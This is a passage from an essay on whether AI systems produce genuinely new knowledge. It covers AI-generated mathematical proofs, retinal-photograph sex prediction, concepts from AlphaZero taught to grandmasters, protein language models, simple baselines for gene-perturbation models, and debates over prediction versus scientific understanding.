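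None of these proofs can be an average of known answers, because no answers were known, and blending failed proofs doesn't produce a correct one. The exponent of matrix multiplication is an especially clear example. The usual method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, and the exponent ω is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, since the result has n² entries. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that ω = 2, but OpenAI's system proved that it is 9/4.

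Another kind of evidence is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse everywhere if it is reversible near every point, in the sense that a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, the problem dated from 1939, and mathematicians had verified the counterexample by the next morning. When Cook asked Claude about the conjecture a couple of days later, in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, it answered that nobody had found a counterexample.

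What a model learns from text can even hinder its work. Anthropic (2026) reports that in earlier work on the Riemann zeta function, Claude was sceptical of its own finding at first and reached the final result only after encouraging prompts. Anthropic suggests that Claude had learned from its training data how hard open problems are.

### What is left of recombination

A sceptic can still say that these systems recombine human concepts. The permanent, the determinant and the invariant subspace are all human ideas, and people posed the questions. OpenAI's notes on earlier AI proofs about the permanent describe a failed argument from the volumes of geometric shapes, then one that used inclusion–exclusion (a way of counting overlapping sets) and cancellation between roots of unity. These are standard tools. The invariant subspace counterexample also had a human precedent. *Invariant subspace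 problem* reports that Per Enflo proposed one in 1975 for Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces in which vectors have lengths but not necessarily angles.

In its broadest form, the claim that the proof is a recombination is true of every proof. Go Check Yourself's audit found that the formal version of Claude's counterexample rests on three standard axioms, and the rest is a long chain of permitted steps. A human proof in the same system would be a recombination in the same sense. Like the objection that every learner relies on assumptions, this one would rule out human discoveries too.

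A narrower claim is that the systems only apply familiar methods in familiar ways. The evidence on this is less complete, but it points against it. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), Tom Gur of Cambridge says that the VP ≠ VNP proofs go far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. Varun Kanade of Oxford adds that the related problem P versus NP will still need new methods. It will take longer to judge whether the ideas in the proofs are useful elsewhere.

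The proofs don't show that a network contained the answers after training. Like AlphaGo Zero, a system that writes proofs can try many possibilities and learn which work, since a checker can reject a false step. The checker matters more as proofs get longer. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof Alpöge and Claude produced is more than 250,000 pages long. A computer can check it, but nobody could read it carefully in a reasonable time.

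### Where answers are harder to check

Most research has no such checker. Mathematicians can check a proposed counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture just by calculating a determinant and showing that the map has no polynomial inverse, for example because it sends two points to the same place. But if a system proposed a new method of training networks, people would have to train networks with and without it, and even then a small improvement could be due to chance.

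The proofs are therefore weaker evidence about fields where feedback is slow or ambiguous. The ARC games don't test those conditions either, since a player soon sees what each action does. ARC Prize is still exploring how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation.

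## Have learned representations taught scientists anything new?

A proof checker can't verify a claim about eyes or cells, so scientists need other evidence that a model has found something real. In a clear case of discovery, the model would use a variable that experts did not supply, and scientists would then identify the variable and confirm it with measurements that don't depend on the model.

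### Sex in photographs of the retina

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, including age, blood pressure, smoking and sex. They then tested the networks on people who were not in the training data. For sex, the AUC was 0.97 both for 12,026 volunteers from UK Biobank, a British health study, and for 999 patients of EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. This means that, given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the model gives the man's the higher score for being male 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

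Eye specialists did not know that a person's sex could be predicted from a photograph of the retina. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, say that this had been inconceivable to specialists. They trained a model on UK Biobank photographs, using software that requires no programming, and got an AUC of 0.93. It correctly classified 86.5% of new UK Biobank photographs and 78.6% of 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Most of the drop came from patients with damage at the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. The model was right for 85.4% of Moorfields patients without such damage and 69.4% of those with it. It also correctly classified 77% of the UK Biobank photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess.

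People chose the cameras and the angle of view, and they recruited the patients. The UK Biobank volunteers were mostly white and fairly healthy, and most of the EyePACS patients had diabetes. People also recorded each patient's sex in the training data, but nobody supplied any description of how men's and women's retinas differ.

The astrophysicist David Hogg and the mathematician Soledad Villar point out in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* (2024) that if a model predicts y from x better than chance on new cases, then x contains information about y. A failed prediction proves much less, because a better model might succeed. For example, Poplin and colleagues' networks explained only 13% of the variance in body mass index, but the photographs may contain more information about it.

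Hand-built features can capture some of the differences. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a model that used known clinical measurements, such as the angles of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. It had an AUC of 0.78 for young adults. Korot and colleagues list 111 images for that model and nearly 1.8 million for the model by Poplin and colleagues, so the gap in accuracy between the two models is not entirely due to the features.

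### From a heat map to a measurement

An AUC doesn't show which differences the network uses. Poplin and colleagues mapped the areas that mattered most to each prediction, and asked eye specialists who didn't know what the model was predicting to look at 100 of the images. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc. But the maps came from separate, smaller networks, which may not have used the same features as the most accurate ones. A highlighted area also doesn't identify a variable, because the area could matter for its size, shape or colour.

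In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network to recognise sex from photographs of the retina, studied maps of what it responded to, and wrote down 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ. They tested all 14 on separate photographs, and nine held up. They retested those nine on another data set, and five held up again, according to *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries*, a conference abstract on the study. Men's retinas had longer blood vessels, with more branches and more branching points. The vessels also covered more of the upper quarter of the retina nearest the temple, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

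These tests measured the photographs directly, so they don't depend on the neural network being right. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If all nine hypotheses had been false, and each retest had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, five or more would have succeeded only about once in 30,000 tries. But the tests weren't really independent, because four of the five findings concern how much of the vessel network is visible.

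Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance, or than 31 non-experts, at telling men's retinas from women's. Afterwards they did much better, with an average gain of 2.63 standard deviations in their scores. We cannot tell from this effect size how many photographs they got right.

This case meets all three conditions, though people still had to turn the maps into hypotheses. The five confirmed measurements may not fully explain the network's predictions. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the features behind the prediction as elusive. Training a simple classifier on only those five measurements would show how much of the network's accuracy they account for.

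### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

Sex was at least a known variable. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero's chess play that had no human label. They assumed that each idea corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. In a given position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and rejects others. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a rejected one. The researchers looked for the v that minimises

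|v₁| + |v₂| + …

subject to

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

So v measures something that stays higher along the preferred line. For ideas about avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. A working version also needs a margin, because v = 0 would otherwise satisfy every condition. Minimizing the sum of absolute values keeps most entries of v at zero, as in the methylation clock.

Most of the directions were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in three ways:

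- They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, which means that the stronger one would score about 61% against the other.
- They tested whether each idea could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the idea, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
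- They kept a direction only if they could reconstruct it better from the activations for AlphaZero's own games than from those for grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1%.

The last filter is a rough test of novelty. An idea that grandmasters know well but seldom get to play could also pass it.

Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the ideas. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, which came with no explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

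| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 25% | 47% |

They improved on eight ideas, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual calculation from these counts gives at least about 0.3. Even with the larger error, the gain is more than two and a half standard errors above zero, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

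In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, AlphaZero's plan sacrifices the queen. The sacrifice works only because the pawn's advance exposed Black's king, and White would otherwise be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles based on this idea before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

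No control group studied other strong games, so the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but doubt that looking for stranger moves would make much difference to players who look for hidden ideas all the time. Answers were marked correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the program. Other chess programs could check whether the moves are good, but not whether the puzzles share a single idea. Schut and colleagues admit that the common element isn't obvious even to them.

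People supplied the rules of chess, the design of the network and its search, the human games used for comparison, and the assumption that concepts are directions in the network's activations. They supplied no chess strategy. The experiment is good evidence that AlphaZero's network contains knowledge that the best human players lacked and could partly learn, but weaker evidence that this knowledge consists of 13 separate concepts.

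### Markers from biological models

In *InterPLM* (2025), Elana Simon and James Zou applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, the protein language model behind ESMFold. In some layers they found more than 2,000 units that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites. One unit responded to a short pattern called the Nudix box, including in a protein where their reference database didn't list it but a second database did. The model had correctly filled a gap in the first database, but biologists already knew the pattern.

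*Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* uses a model's errors as the marker. The researchers adapted RETFound, a network pretrained on retinal photographs, to predict age, with an average error of 2.85 years. They subtracted each person's true age from the prediction. The difference, called the retinal age gap, was associated with heart disease, cancer and death, and with genetic variants, some of them not previously reported. The model had not been trained to predict any of these, so the associations are a real test of the marker.

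But the researchers defined the gap themselves. A network that predicted age perfectly would give everyone a gap of zero, so making the network more accurate could make the marker less useful. The gap also combines everything that makes a retina look old, and it takes further work to find out what that is. The researchers found that the gap correlated with features of the blood vessels.

Delavari and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, used their earlier approach to ask whether diabetic eye disease looks different in men and women. Doctors currently don't consider sex when diagnosing or treating it, except during pregnancy. The researchers selected 2,967 photographs so that the men and women had similar ages, ethnicities, blood sugar levels and severity of disease. Otherwise a network might have told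 the sexes apart by, say, how advanced the disease was. Their maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women and the optic disc and large vessels in men. This pattern is a hypothesis that hasn't yet been tested by measurement. The 14 retinal differences were once at the same stage, and nine of them failed one of the two later tests.

### Evolution without physics

A model can also predict something well without learning the mechanism that scientists care about. Protein language models are an example. Positions that touch in a folded protein tend to change together over evolution, and biologists used these correlations to predict structure long before protein language models existed.

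Zhidian Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, tested how ESM-2 finds contacts. They changed one amino acid at a time and recorded how the model's predictions at every other position changed. This gave a table of linked pairs that they could compare directly with the tables that older, linear methods compute from related sequences. They also hid most of a protein, revealing only short stretches around two positions that touch. The model often recovered the contact once these stretches were long enough. They concluded that it recognises pairs of short patterns that evolve together and has stored the statistics linking them. It doesn't seem to work out how the whole chain would fold.

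These statistics are still real structure, and no one gave the model a list of linked patterns. As with the map that language models learn from text, the question is how far the structure extends. A model that has learned which patterns occur together can do well on proteins with many relatives, but it has little basis for predictions about a protein unlike any in nature.

Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested this more directly in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They studied four programs, including AlphaFold 3, that predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. One test used an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The researchers replaced all the amino acids lining the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. The programs still put ATP in the same site. When the researchers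 instead used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that should fill the site, the predictions were still biased towards the original position, and some contained overlapping atoms.

Nobody made these altered proteins, and some of them might not fold. The programs also have to put the molecule somewhere, so its position alone doesn't show that they predict strong binding. But two atoms can't occupy the same space in any protein. The overlaps suggest that the programs rely heavily on the many similar enzymes in their training data with ATP in that place, and only weakly capture the physical reasons it binds there.

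### Losing to addition

Any claim that a model has learned biology also needs a comparison with a simple method. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders made this comparison in *Nature Methods* in 2025 for models that predict how a cell responds when researchers alter its genes. They used data from an experiment in which biologists had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other half.

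The simple rival just adds the two separate effects. If δ_A is the list of changes in every gene's activity after activating gene A, it predicts

δ_AB = δ_A + δ_B

This formula can't represent any interaction between A and B, and interactions are the main reason to study pairs. Yet it had a smaller error than all seven deep-learning models in the comparison, five of which had been pretrained on large single-cell datasets. For genes that nobody had altered in the training data, none of the models consistently did better than predicting the average effect.

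Miller and colleagues replied later that year that the usual ways of scoring these predictions are misleading. Most genes barely respond to any one change, so a score averaged over all genes favors models that predict almost no change. Using scores calibrated to give more weight to the genes that respond, they found that deep-learning models do beat uninformative baselines such as the average effect. The additive formula is harder to beat because it uses measurements of both genes.

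The result shows that whatever the pretrained models had learned about cells gave them little advantage on this task, and that a low error here would be poor evidence of an internal model of the cell. It does not prove that the models learned nothing about cells.

### What a whole model can reveal

In a traditional scientific model, each part stands for something. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, use the example of a researcher who studies grades in Portuguese schools. Her first model is

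maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − average Portuguese grade)

She can read the strength of the association, 0.77, directly. A neural network that uses everything recorded about the students cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights can be interpreted this way. Freiesleben and colleagues cite a unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees.

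They propose asking questions of the whole model instead. Let X be everything recorded about a student, X_p the Portuguese grade and Y the maths grade. If the network f is the best possible predictor in squared error, then f(X) is the average maths grade of students with those characteristics. Averaging its predictions over all students with Portuguese grade p therefore gives

E[f(X) | X_p = p] = E[Y | X_p = p]

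The right-hand side is a fact about students and contains no term for the network. Real networks are only approximately optimal, so Freiesleben and colleagues also estimate the uncertainty.

The method doesn't require researchers to interpret any weights, but they have to choose the question, so it can't reveal a variable that nobody thought of. It also finds only associations, so it can't show whether more Portuguese lessons would improve students' maths.

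Freiesleben and colleagues were too pessimistic when they called the analysis of single model elements a "hopeless enterprise". In a network that does modular addition, researchers have since replaced most of the neurons in one layer with formulas, and the network's performance hardly dropped. But the warning against such analysis is still a good one for large models.

### Is prediction enough?

Hogg and Villar argue that machine learning and natural science have different standards for success. In machine learning, a model is good if it predicts data held back from training, whatever its internal variables are. In natural science, the most important discoveries are about what lies behind the data, such as quarks or natural selection. Physicists also expect a theory to explain several kinds of data and fit with other well-tested principles.

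They illustrate this with the expansion of the universe. Edwin Hubble found that the further away a galaxy is, the faster it recedes:

v = H · d

Hogg and Villar say that if Hubble had announced a neural network that could predict the speeds of new galaxies, nobody would have thought it important. Hubble's equation, v = Hd, also shows that the time a galaxy needs to cover its distance at its present speed, d/v = 1/H, is the same for every galaxy. With the modern value of H, this is about 14 billion years, a first estimate of the age of the universe. A network could predict every speed correctly without anyone noticing that the distances and speeds imply a common beginning.

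Their other example is less convincing. They say Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets no better than Ptolemy's system, and that astronomers preferred them because they fitted other new ideas. But Kepler's tables were far more accurate than earlier ones. Copernicus would have been a better example, since his system put the Sun at the centre without predicting much better than Ptolemy's.

Hogg and Villar also warn about using a model's predictions as if they were measurements. Poplin and colleagues' blood pressure predictions show the problem. They explained 36% of the variance, and the average blood pressure was about 137. A predictor that minimises squared error pulls its answers towards the average, and if the relationship is linear, the mean prediction for people whose true value is y is

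137 + 0.36 × (y − 137)

For patients with a true value of 160, that gives a prediction of about 145. Averaging over more patients removes the random errors but leaves the 15-point underestimate. Poplin and colleagues did find that their predictions levelled off above about 150.

Hogg and Villar still recommend machine learning for parts of a project that scientists don't need to understand, such as removing the Milky Way's glow from maps of the early universe's radiation. They also think it can find unusual objects and propose materials to test. In 2024 they wrote that it had not yet led to any important fundamental discoveries, but that such discoveries were "not inconceivable".

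The opposite view is that predictive models could replace a good deal of scientific theory. Scientists favour straight lines and short equations partly because people once had to do the calculations by hand, and computers have removed that constraint. On this view, a model that keeps predicting well on data from new laboratories and new groups of people deserves as much trust as an equation, even if nobody can follow its workings. People would still decide what to measure and which errors matter. The methylation clock fits this view well, because its main lesson was how accurately the marks predict age, which doesn't depend on what the 353 weights mean.

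This view has some merit. Observations outlast theories, and Hogg and Villar themselves suggest that natural science might benefit from moving slightly in this direction. There may also be no short theory of how a particular protein folds. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Hogg and Villar define natural science by the aim of understanding, and don't count being able to predict or control something as understanding it. They admit that it is a bit unfair to leave out practical questions, such as which proteins might help treat diabetes.

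But held-out data can test a model only under conditions that someone has already recorded. The orbit model predicted planets' positions almost perfectly but failed to predict forces. The proteins with altered binding sites are a similar case. An explicit theory is easier to apply to a new problem because people can take it apart and combine its pieces with other knowledge, as they did with Hubble's equation.

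Most of the models here did not run experiments, which can test conditions missing from existing data. *Who's Working On It?* describes such systems as "piggybacking on data collected by human scientists". It acknowledges that they can find connections no human has found, but argues that a system has to choose experiments and learn from the results before it can tell causes from correlations.

A robot at the University of Liverpool chose and ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a catalyst mixture that produced hydrogen about six times as fast as the one it started with. People had picked the ten ingredients it could vary, and the search did not show why the best mixture worked.
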